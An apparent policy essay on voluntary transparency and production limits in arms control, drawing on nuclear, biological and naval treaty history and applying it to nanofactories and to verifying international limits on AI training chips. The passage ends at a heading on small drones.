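After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control the Soviet Union's short-range nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances, which allowed it to return them in a crisis.

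Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges that also covered nuclear mines and air-defence warheads. Boris Yeltsin extended these pledges in January 1992. By May 1992 Russia had brought home the short-range weapons from the other former Soviet republics, and in July Bush said that the American withdrawals were complete. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in the summer of 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

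The speed was valuable because an orderly withdrawal might soon have become impossible. It also meant the two governments exchanged no inventories and arranged no inspections. Western estimates of the Soviet stock in 1991 ran from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000. Russia later said it had cut its stock by three-quarters, which would leave between 3,000 and more than 5,000. Nobody outside the Russian government can say where in that range the true number lies, because the two governments had not agreed on a starting count.

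In 2004 an American official complained that Russia had not carried out all its pledges on ground-based weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the steps had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. No treaty on short-range nuclear weapons followed. In 2023 the US Congress ordered work on a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a type that the United States had taken off patrol under the 1991 pledge.

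### Annual reports on biology

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year to reduce doubts and suspicions about each other's work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) recounts how experts from 39 states worked out the details the following spring. The parties now report on high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, laws and publication policies. Since 1991 they have also reported on past weapons programmes and vaccine plants.

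The only production facilities the forms cover are plants that make vaccines for people. The Russian plant at Pokrov, which had hardened bunkers, made vaccines for livestock, so the forms would not have covered it. Russia has proposed adding animal vaccine plants, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025).

Participation has grown, with 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, from about 60 per cent of the members, according to CBW Events. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had reported that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit expected a new record (*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The unit's chief said that August that only 63 states had reported in each of the previous six years and that 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, *The Sixth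 Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

Few people seem to use the reports. About 65 per cent of the reports for 2025 were open only to other member states. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled the officials who prepare them. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, and 7 per cent, or about four people, said they looked at them regularly. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also list low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis among the scheme's weaknesses.

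The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has four staff and no power to inspect. Its chief told members that the reports they exchange are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, while its Biopreparat organisation was still working on weapons. In 1992 Russia used a new form on past programmes to admit that an offensive programme had run until March of that year, but Yeltsin had already acknowledged it publicly.

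After almost forty years of reporting, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) still has no binding system of verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the chair of the group working to strengthen the convention cited a calculation that members had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the draft report. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Only one week of talks remained, in December.

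| Measure | What states disclosed | Who could check | Binding agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming memorandum, 1989 | Chemical weapons data and some sites | Each other's inspectors, at declared sites | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from 1997 |
| Fissile production halts, 1989–1996 | That production for weapons had stopped or would stop | Mostly foreign intelligence | US-Russian reactor agreement of 1997, but no general treaty |
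| Plutonium guidelines, 1997 | Yearly civilian stocks | Nobody under the guidelines | None |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Types of weapon, with no agreed inventory | Foreign intelligence | None |
| Biological reports, since 1987 | Laboratories, biodefence, outbreaks, vaccine plants | Nobody | None so far |

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a state can choose what to show. The Soviet Union did this in its biological reports, and both sides did in the first Wyoming visits. Supporters can reply that access may widen with practice, since the Wyoming inspectors later chose sites from the other side's list. An omission revealed by a defector or a new government may also help other governments judge the state in future, though the revelation may come too late to stop a build-up.

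Voluntary measures also lack penalties. Péczeli points out that without a legal obligation, it is harder to persuade allies to condemn or sanction a violator. Without inspections, a government may have to reveal its intelligence methods to show that a violation occurred. If both sides have taken matching steps and one goes back on them, the other can reverse its own. Péczeli suggests deterring violations of a pledge not to hack nuclear command systems by threatening to respond in kind.

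China's silence on plutonium shows how easily a state can stop reporting voluntarily. There are similar doubts about AI companies' voluntary commitments. A state can also leave a binding agreement abruptly, as the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, though a treaty usually requires formal notice. If a state that has published a figure every year omits one, the omission is a warning, but only if someone has been reading the figures.

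False reassurance is the more serious danger, because a government that believes misleading reports may be worse off than one that has none. Governments can reduce this risk by treating reports as claims to investigate and by not cutting their defences or intelligence work because of them, though they may find such cuts hard to resist when money is short.

Some members of the Biological Weapons Convention also see voluntary transparency as a distraction from formal verification, according to CBW Events, while others see it as a way to test ideas for verification. The four cases partly support both views. Negotiators designed the Wyoming exchange to support a verified treaty on which talks were already well advanced. No such treaty soon followed the biological reports, and the talks that might have produced one collapsed in 2001. Voluntary transparency seems to work better as practice for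 a goal that states have already agreed on than as a way to bring about that agreement.

### What a scheme could establish about a small production base

Suppose a country has built 12 early nanofactories at three sites, all of the slow kind that Gubrud expects to need special materials. It publishes their number, location and output, and invites a rival's specialists to inspect them. The visitors could count the machines, compare the logs with the products and take samples. Both governments would also learn from this trial inspection how long a proper count takes and which secrets it exposes, instead of having to guess during treaty negotiations.

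Visitors could use records of the special material to look for undeclared machines. If each machine uses 100 kg a year, the 12 declared machines use 1,200 kg. If suppliers report delivering 1,400 kg and nobody can show the remaining 200 kg in storage, it could have kept up to two hidden machines running all year. There could be more than two if suppliers left out some deliveries or the country had a secret source or older stock. Visitors could not rule those out without the right to search elsewhere.

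At most, the scheme could establish a dated count of the declared machines, good evidence of what they had made, and a rough upper limit on how many undeclared machines the known suppliers could have kept supplied. That would be a better baseline than ever existed for Soviet short-range weapons. The scheme would not show what the country intended or bind its next government.

The count would also go out of date faster as production capacity grew faster. Under the Biological Weapons Convention's timetable, a state reports each calendar year's activities by 15 April of the next, so a plant that opens on 1 January can stay unreported for fifteen and a half months. If its capacity doubles every year, it will have grown about 2.4 times by then. If it doubles every month, it could have grown more than 46,000 times. At that speed, the two governments would need meters that report continuously, and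 would have to install them while there were still few machines to connect.

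## Why agreement is easier before a crisis, and when it is not

Supporters of production limits think governments should agree while neither side has much to lose, such as when two states are connecting their first dozen nanofactories to meters. They think this is the best time because a state that has pulled ahead, built up an industry or begun to fear an attack will demand more and trust less. Critics reply that governments know too little about a young technology to regulate it, or that only states without a serious quarrel ever reach such agreements.

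### What a race is worth

Suppose states A and B can either race to build a new weapon or accept a mutual limit. Winning is worth 100 to either state, losing is worth −100, and racing costs 20 whatever the result. A limit that both sides keep is worth 0. If p is A's chance of winning, it can expect the race to be worth

**100p − 100(1 − p) − 20 = 200p − 120**

A state expects to gain from racing only if its chance of winning, p, is greater than 0.6. At even odds each state expects to lose 20 by racing, so both should prefer the limit.

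While nobody knows which country will lead, each may put its own chance at about 0.5. Suppose A later moves ahead and both governments put A's chance at 0.8. A now expects to gain 40 from a race and will refuse an equal limit, while B expects to lose 80. They could still make a deal, because A would accept any compensation worth more than 40 and B would gain by giving up anything worth less than 80. But the compensation might have to be a higher ceiling for A, which would leave B less secure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal ceilings of this kind, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio until Japan left the treaty.

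Even when governments act early, they may overestimate their chances of winning a race. If A and B each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, they can't both be right, but both will race. Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, put the American share of the world's military research and development at about two-thirds, and quoted official documents that made superiority the goal. A government in that position may expect to win races in technologies that nobody has built yet.

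Agreement is also easier when racing costs more. In the example, both states prefer the limit when A's chance is between 0.4 and 0.6. If racing cost 40, the range would widen to between 0.3 and 0.7, but if it cost only 5, the range would shrink to between 0.475 and 0.525. Mature nanofactories would make weapons cheaply, so even a slight lead could end a government's interest in a limit. Early machines would be slow and expensive, which leaves more room for agreement.

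### Fewer defenders and smaller mistakes

Once an armed force has a weapon, commanders plan around it and companies earn money from it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that governments may find it easier to ban weapons that their forces do not yet rely on for defence. Their earlier report for the Washington think tank CNAS, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), adds that such weapons have fewer advocates inside the bureaucracy. It also summarises work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that widely deployed weapons tend to be hard to regulate, but that attempts to regulate new weapons have a mixed record.

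Civilian industry would also oppose a production limit. Hospitals and power companies that already depended on general-purpose nanofactories would have as much reason as the military to oppose it. Before these machines exist, only researchers and a few investors have a direct stake in them.

Inspectors need time to learn their work. Nuclear inspectors had made routine visits for almost thirty years before discoveries in Iraq showed that they also had to look for undeclared plants. In 2017 Altmann thought that traditional verification methods could still work for about two more decades if governments had the political will.

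Inspectors' mistakes also do less damage early on. Suppose inspectors overlook one machine in six, each machine can make 10 weapons a year, and 10,000 weapons are militarily important. If a country has 12 machines, the two overlooked machines would need at least 8.4 years to produce that many, assuming the hidden capacity doubles every year. If it has 1,200 machines, the 200 overlooked would need only 2.2 years. If capacity doubles every month instead, the times fall to about twelve months and five and a half months. An early start still helps, but inspectors would have to correct their mistake within a year.

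### Fear of the rival's head start

In a crisis, A has to consider whether B has already started to build. If the odds are again even and both start at once, each can expect −20. If one starts first, it gets a head start before the other notices and follows. If this raises its chance of winning to 55 per cent, starting first is worth −10 and starting second −30.

If A is sure that B will keep to the limit, A does best to keep to it too, because keeping to it is worth 0 and starting to build is worth −10. But if A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is starting now, waiting is worth −18 on average and starting is worth −16, so A will start even though it would have preferred not to race. B may reason the same way about A, and then both will lose 20.

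The level of suspicion at which this happens depends on the size of the head start:

| First starter's chance of winning | Value of starting first | Value of starting second | Suspicion above which a state should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | −20 | None: it should always wait |
| 55% | −10 | −30 | 50% |
| 58% | −4 | −36 | 20% |
| 60% | 0 | −40 | Any suspicion at all |

Above 60 per cent, a state gains by starting even if it trusts its rival completely.

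A crisis tends to raise both suspicion and the value of a head start. Governments expect the worst of each other, and if they also expel inspectors, they will take longer to notice a build-up. New weapons have also often left less time to react. Altmann gives the example of nuclear bombers, which took hours to reach their targets, and the ballistic missiles that followed, which take 10 to 35 minutes. With self-expanding factories, a state that starts one doubling time before its rival has twice the capacity, so the bottom row of the table would be easy to reach.

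In practice, A could ask for an immediate inspection of B's plants instead of waiting or racing. A clean result would reduce A's suspicion. But A can count on being let in only if B agreed to short-notice inspections before the crisis.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty with acting early. While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The difficulty of late changes is a reason to limit production early, but anyone proposing such limits must still address the uncertainty about which ones will be needed.

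The laws of war from around 1900 show how early rules can go wrong. Lamberth and Scharre point out that European governments foresaw the great suffering that gas, aircraft and submarines would cause, but misjudged how armed forces would use them. The 1899 declaration on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so it did not cover the attack at Ypres in April 1915, when German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. A 1907 rule protected "undefended" cities from bombing, but its drafters did not foresee how little any city could do to defend itself from the air. Submarines had to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed them to fire from even lightly armed ships.

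Most of these rules governed conduct in war, when the pressure to break them was greatest. A production limit would operate mainly in peacetime, when CNAS thinks complicated rules may be more workable. However, CNAS finds that preventive rules are more likely to succeed if they concern a weapon's purpose, as the blinding-laser protocol does, rather than technical details that may change. A production limit has to specify machines or ingredients. If governments in 1900 had tried to prevent bombing by capping the hydrogen supply for airships, the cap would not have restricted aeroplanes.

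Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to choose options that they can easily correct. Negotiators could therefore give the first ceiling a short term and let members amend the list of controlled machines by vote. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons, for example, had a term of only five years. But a fixed term also makes it easier for a state that has moved ahead to leave when the term ends.

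Governments could instead agree early on procedures such as inspection rights and voting rules, and set the ceiling once they know what the machines can do. This is close to the view of Péczeli, who argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development. However, by the time governments know enough to set a good ceiling, they may also know who is winning. They would have to set it after learning what the first machines can do but before anyone has a clear lead, and this period may be short or never occur.

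### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can, because of what he called the arms control paradox. In his view, the more strongly states are driven to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, so they can agree on limits only when they hardly need them.

Two recent papers from the National Institute for Public Policy, which Gray helped to found, apply his argument to the present. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that American negotiators hope to stabilise, and that they need their arms build-ups to do it. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, examines a century of agreements and concludes that hostile states ignore limits that become inconvenient while the United States keeps to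 them. She rejects the idea that negotiating by itself improves relations. In the foreword, the strategist Keith Payne argues that hostility eases first and arms control can then make progress.

To express this objection in the payoff example, suppose A wants to expand and values winning at 300 instead of 100. It will race whenever its chance of winning is above 0.3, and at even odds it expects to gain 80 from racing. Such a state would refuse an equal limit whether it was proposed early or late.

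Even hostile states may both expect to lose by racing. CNAS notes that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several successful agreements despite their hostility. Critics can reply that the superpowers gave up only what they did not much want, and Lamberth and Scharre partly agree, finding that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of limited military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but governments have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons because they are less useful.

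Some of Dodge's evidence is weaker than it looks. She notes that the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and lethality of its nuclear warheads after the SALT I agreement of 1972, contrary to American expectations. But SALT I capped missile launchers, not warheads, so both superpowers could legally put more warheads on each missile, and both did. The buildup is better evidence that negotiators limited the wrong thing than that rivals cannot agree.

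Gray's paradox is also hard to test, because whenever an agreement succeeds, a supporter can say the two sides must not have needed it. A fair test requires judging how tense relations were without looking at whether the agreement worked.

### During the Cuban missile crisis and soon after it

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known crisis that led to arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union reached some agreement even during its thirteen days. The Soviets promised to remove their missiles from Cuba, and the Americans promised not to invade the island and, secretly, to withdraw their own missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro refused to admit United Nations inspectors, so American ships and aircraft counted the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet freighters. The bargain ended the crisis, but it covered only weapons in particular places and did not limit what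 either country's factories could make.

More general agreements followed within a year. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, and on 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In October the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967.

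The crisis gave the leaders a reason to finish a test ban that negotiators had been discussing since 1958 and had mostly settled. Governments have done no similar preparation for a limit on factories, so alarm over a new weapon might fade before they had a treaty ready to sign.

The same fright encouraged the Soviet Union to rearm. It had a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the crisis and about 1,600 ten years later. Neither the hotline nor the test ban restricted the factories that built them.

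BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* concludes from the early attempts to control atomic energy that a sense of crisis can make radical proposals acceptable. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the paper warns that the dangers of future technologies may not be as visible before governments try to control them. Even a recent catastrophe may not be enough to secure agreement, since the Baruch Plan failed within about a year and a half of Hiroshima.

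Waiting for a crisis is particularly risky when production can expand quickly. If a factory's capacity doubled every day, it would grow more than 8,000-fold in thirteen days. Governments might not have a calmer period afterwards in which to negotiate a limit.

### Six limits compared

If both the supporters of early action and Gray were right, early limits would hold only between states on good terms. Six agreements give a rough test:

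| Agreement | Had states deployed the weapon? | Were relations tense? | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Yes, and they were building more battleships | Somewhat: wartime allies had become naval rivals | Mostly, until it expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | No significant weapons on the continent | Yes: Cold War dispute over Berlin | Yes |
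| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | No weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Yes: Cold War and Vietnam War | Yes, on the public evidence |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | No nuclear weapons on the seabed | Yes, but they were easing | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Yes, in large stockpiles | No: the Cold War had just ended | Mostly, with serious violations |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | No, but prototypes existed | No | Yes, so far |

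All four limits on undeployed weapons held, and rivals agreed on three of them during the Cold War. This counts against Gray's claim that arms control must fail between hostile states. The two limits on deployed weapons had a less consistent record. The Washington treaty came closest to a production limit because it largely stopped the naval powers from building new battleships for ten years. They then competed in cruisers, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number.

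However, the four preventive limits required their members to give up little. Nuclear missiles on the seabed would have had few advantages over missiles in submarines, which can move. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment from the seabed, but the United States relied on underwater sensors to track submarines. The seabed treaty therefore banned only weapons of mass destruction and left useful equipment such as these sensors legal. None of the four treaties limited factories or a technology that civilian industry depended on.

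The choice of cases matters too. Lamberth and Scharre include biological weapons among their examples of successful preventive regulation, although the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme in violation of the ban. If we add that convention and the 1899 rules on gas and balloons as failures, only four of seven preventive limits held. The table also leaves out talks that produced no treaty, such as those at the Washington conference, where Britain proposed a ban on submarines and France and other countries refused. A proper test of timing would need a list of every serious attempt to limit a weapon.

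Lamberth and Scharre explain the record mainly by how much states want a limit and how practical it is. Agreement is easier when the rules are clear, compliance can be checked and only a few countries need to take part. Earlier agreements on related subjects also help, as the landmine ban did for the later ban on cluster munitions. On this view, starting early helps partly because states can begin with a modest agreement. For example, a few countries with early nanofactories could agree to exchange production figures before they tried to set a ceiling.

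### When a crisis strikes a standing agreement

A state that is already bound by a production limit when a crisis begins can keep to the limit, cheat or withdraw. Most modern arms control treaties allow a state to withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six. If a state broke the limit on the day it gave notice and its capacity doubled every month, it would have eight times its original capacity after three months and 64 times after six.

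Fear of war can drive members out of a treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Finland and Lithuania also announced plans to make mines again. Under the treaty, a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. None of the five was at war, so all could leave after six months. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

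When one member leaves an agreement, those that kept spare plants can rebuild fastest, and the others may regret closing theirs. A government may also begin to rebuild without leaving the agreement. Trachtenberg suggests that Russia may have loaded more warheads onto its missiles after it suspended New START, when American inspectors could not check.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states keep to an agreement, whatever its legal status, mostly because they fear that others will respond in kind if they break it. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, they declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Members of a production limit could agree on such responses in advance instead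 of having to devise them in a crisis.

In 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a second London treaty that limited new battleships to 14-inch guns, but an "escalator clause" allowed 16-inch guns if Japan did not accept the limit. Japan refused, and the higher limit took effect. In 1938 the three countries also raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The arrangement freed them from limits that Japan ignored, but it did not restrain Japan, which was already building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

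The 2015 agreement with Iran used a different method, known as snapback. After a complaint of serious non-performance, the old United Nations sanctions would return in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but not the return of sanctions. The procedure worked as written in September 2025, but Britain, France and Germany completed it only six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. A response agreed in advance speeds up a decision only if some government is willing to start it.

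An automatic response would not depend on that willingness. Suppose that, in the payoff example, such a response reduced the first starter's chance of winning from 60 to 55 per cent. A state that would have started on the slightest suspicion could then wait until it thought its rival was more likely than not to be building.

But automatic responses need safeguards against false alarms. If a treaty covers 50 sites and each site's monitoring equipment has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, members should expect a failure every two months, so they cannot treat each one as permission to build weapons. They could instead agree that a lost signal leads to an inspection within two days, that a refused inspection lets the others raise their ceilings by a fixed amount, and that only proof of a hidden plant ends the limit.

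They could also require two instruments to fail before an alarm counts. If each instrument fails independently in 1 per cent of months, both will fail in the same month at one of the 50 sites only about once in 17 years. But a power cut or a cyberattack could disable both at once, and in a crisis, members might be unwilling to wait two days for the inspectors.

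## AI chips, data centres and mass-produced autonomous weapons

A production limit needs something that inspectors can count, and recent proposals for controlling AI mostly focus on chips. Developers train an AI system by using specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers in a program until its answers improve. The most capable systems need thousands of these chips. Very few companies can make them, and a large data centre full of them can use as much electricity as a small city. Small armed drones are much harder to count because ordinary workshops can assemble them from civilian parts.

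AI chips and uranium centrifuges are not weapons, but both can help make something dangerous, and both have civilian uses. Enriched uranium stays scarce after it is made, whereas anyone who obtains the file of a trained AI system can copy it. A limit on chips therefore has to take effect before training is finished.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Chip factories print circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably makes most AI chips at only two or three plants. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit.

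| Step | What the owner could declare | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (ASML) | Each machine, its buyer and its location | Serial numbers, and whether the machine is still where the buyer installed it |
| Processors (mainly TSMC) | Wafers started, good chips and rejects | Production logs and the destruction of rejects |
| Memory (three companies) | Units made and sold | Whether memory sales match the number of processors |
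| Packaging and testing (mainly TSMC) | Finished AI chips, with serial numbers | Samples of the chips and test records |
| Servers and transport | Buyers and destinations | Seals, and the number of chips on arrival |
| Data centres | Location, chips and power supply | The chips themselves, camera records, electricity use and satellite images |

Inspectors could draw up a balance for chips much as they do for plutonium. Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large processors on each, or 600,000 in all. It declares 420,000 good chips and 180,000 rejects, but 4,200 of the rejects work and the owner sells them secretly. If every finished chip needs five units of memory, the declared chips account for 2.1 million units. The hidden chips need another 21,000, which should appear in the memory companies' sales. To conceal them, the owner would have to falsify records at two companies,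 possibly in two countries.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. About 500 data centres already have more than 10 megawatts of power, and a developer could spread its training over several of them. More efficient chips will also make small sites harder to notice.

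China is building its own chip supply chain, so inspectors could not rely only on records from companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Arranging inspections in Taiwan would also be difficult because China does not recognise it as a state. Nuclear inspectors already work there under an arrangement with the United States, which might serve as a model for chip inspections.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

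The most detailed scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects AI much more capable than humans to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

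The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. Anyone could train a system without permission using fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, as would further training above 10^23 for systems that existed before the agreement.

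Other proposals are more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set numerical limits. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training only above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. MIRI's researchers chose a low figure because nobody can predict at what scale a system becomes dangerous. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit.

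The rules on chips make the training limits enforceable. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would report each transfer two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

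Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but each sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole governing council. The draft is stricter about equipment because a chip lasts only a few years, while a country that acquired a factory and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

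The draft would also let the council cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that allowed for replacements and modest growth, to prevent a quick breakout. It gives no figure. If the world kept 20 million chips in use and each lasted five years, replacement alone would require 4 million a year. Factories able to make 10 million a year would then be running at 40 per cent of capacity, and a state that left the agreement could more than double its output at once. The council would have to limit factories as well as their output to lengthen the breakout time.

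Caps on chip production have attracted less interest than other controls on chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include such caps, while seven would register the location of chips. Most would let the number of chips grow but control how their owners use them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place keeps the breakout time short. If countries dismantled their chips and factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The researchers decided against this because chips also run useful AI systems. Their plan instead requires a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, during which the others could remove its means of building dangerous AI. In extreme cases, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a site. A nuclear power might not accept its rivals' right to do this, even if it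 had signed the agreement.

### How many chips could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten start from data by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips, or about 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. This is similar to Fetter's margin for the largest nuclear stockpiles.

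The figure is a rough upper bound. Many of the missing chips may belong to ordinary businesses that publish nothing, rather than being in secret military data centres. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch used permits, company documents and satellite images to search for large data centres, but not small ones, and those it found held only 15 per cent of the chips.

A million chips in one place would need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, and would be very hard to hide. Smaller groups are easier. The table combines their findings on detection with MIRI's assumption that an H100 in training does about 10^15 useful operations a second:

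| Hidden group of H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 117 days | Very large power lines and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital |
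| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | 320 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can generally detect a facility of 10,000 H100s if its owner has not tried to disguise it. Evidence on how large a facility must be to be detected is limited, and comes mainly from one computer program that searched satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better.

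Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. A site might pass as a cryptocurrency mine, since some mines also use hundreds of megawatts around the clock. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) add that inspectors would struggle to find a data centre under water, or any hidden site with good security. They suggest checking declared data centres for secret rooms and asking suppliers about other specialised equipment.

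A government with 10,000 hidden chips could break MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day. The draft gives a state five days just to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, so the breakout condition would fail for that limit. Breaking the limit need not be a disaster, since many existing systems have passed it without destroying anything. If dangerous systems need 10^27 operations, the same site would have to run undetected for more than three years, which gives informants and spies more time to expose it.

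### A ceiling that weakens as algorithms improve

The times in the table will not stay the same. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable system with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues put the gain at about three times a year. After three years, developers would need only a twenty-seventh as many operations:

**3 × 3 × 3 = 27**

After three years, a fixed limit of 10^24 operations would allow a system that would take 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass even 10^25, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. To hold capabilities constant over those three years, the council would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 and the threshold for monitored groups from 16 H100s to less than one.

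Lowering the limit that far would soon bring inspectors into private homes. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. After four years of threefold annual gains, one consumer machine could do as much as 8 to 27 H100s can now. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Hidden sites also become more dangerous as training methods improve. A site with 10,000 H100s would need 3.2 years to train a system that takes 10^27 operations with today's methods. With the methods available three years from now, the same site would need 43 days.

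The threefold rate is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the operations needed for a given result halve about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of about five to fourteen months. Over three years, that range implies a 6-fold to nearly 150-fold improvement, and the hidden site would need anywhere from six and a half months down to eight days. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues attribute a sevenfold gain to a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models.

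For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and training spread over many sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the MIRI researchers are right, a limit on chips alone would work for only a few years, and a lasting limit would require the controls on research that production limits were meant to avoid.

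Counting only new chips would not solve the problem either. Some proposals would do this because new production should soon exceed the existing stock, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock doubled every year, a million hidden chips would fall from 5 per cent of it to 0.6 per cent in three years. In that time, better methods could make those chips 27 times as useful to whoever hid them.

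### Small drones from civilian parts

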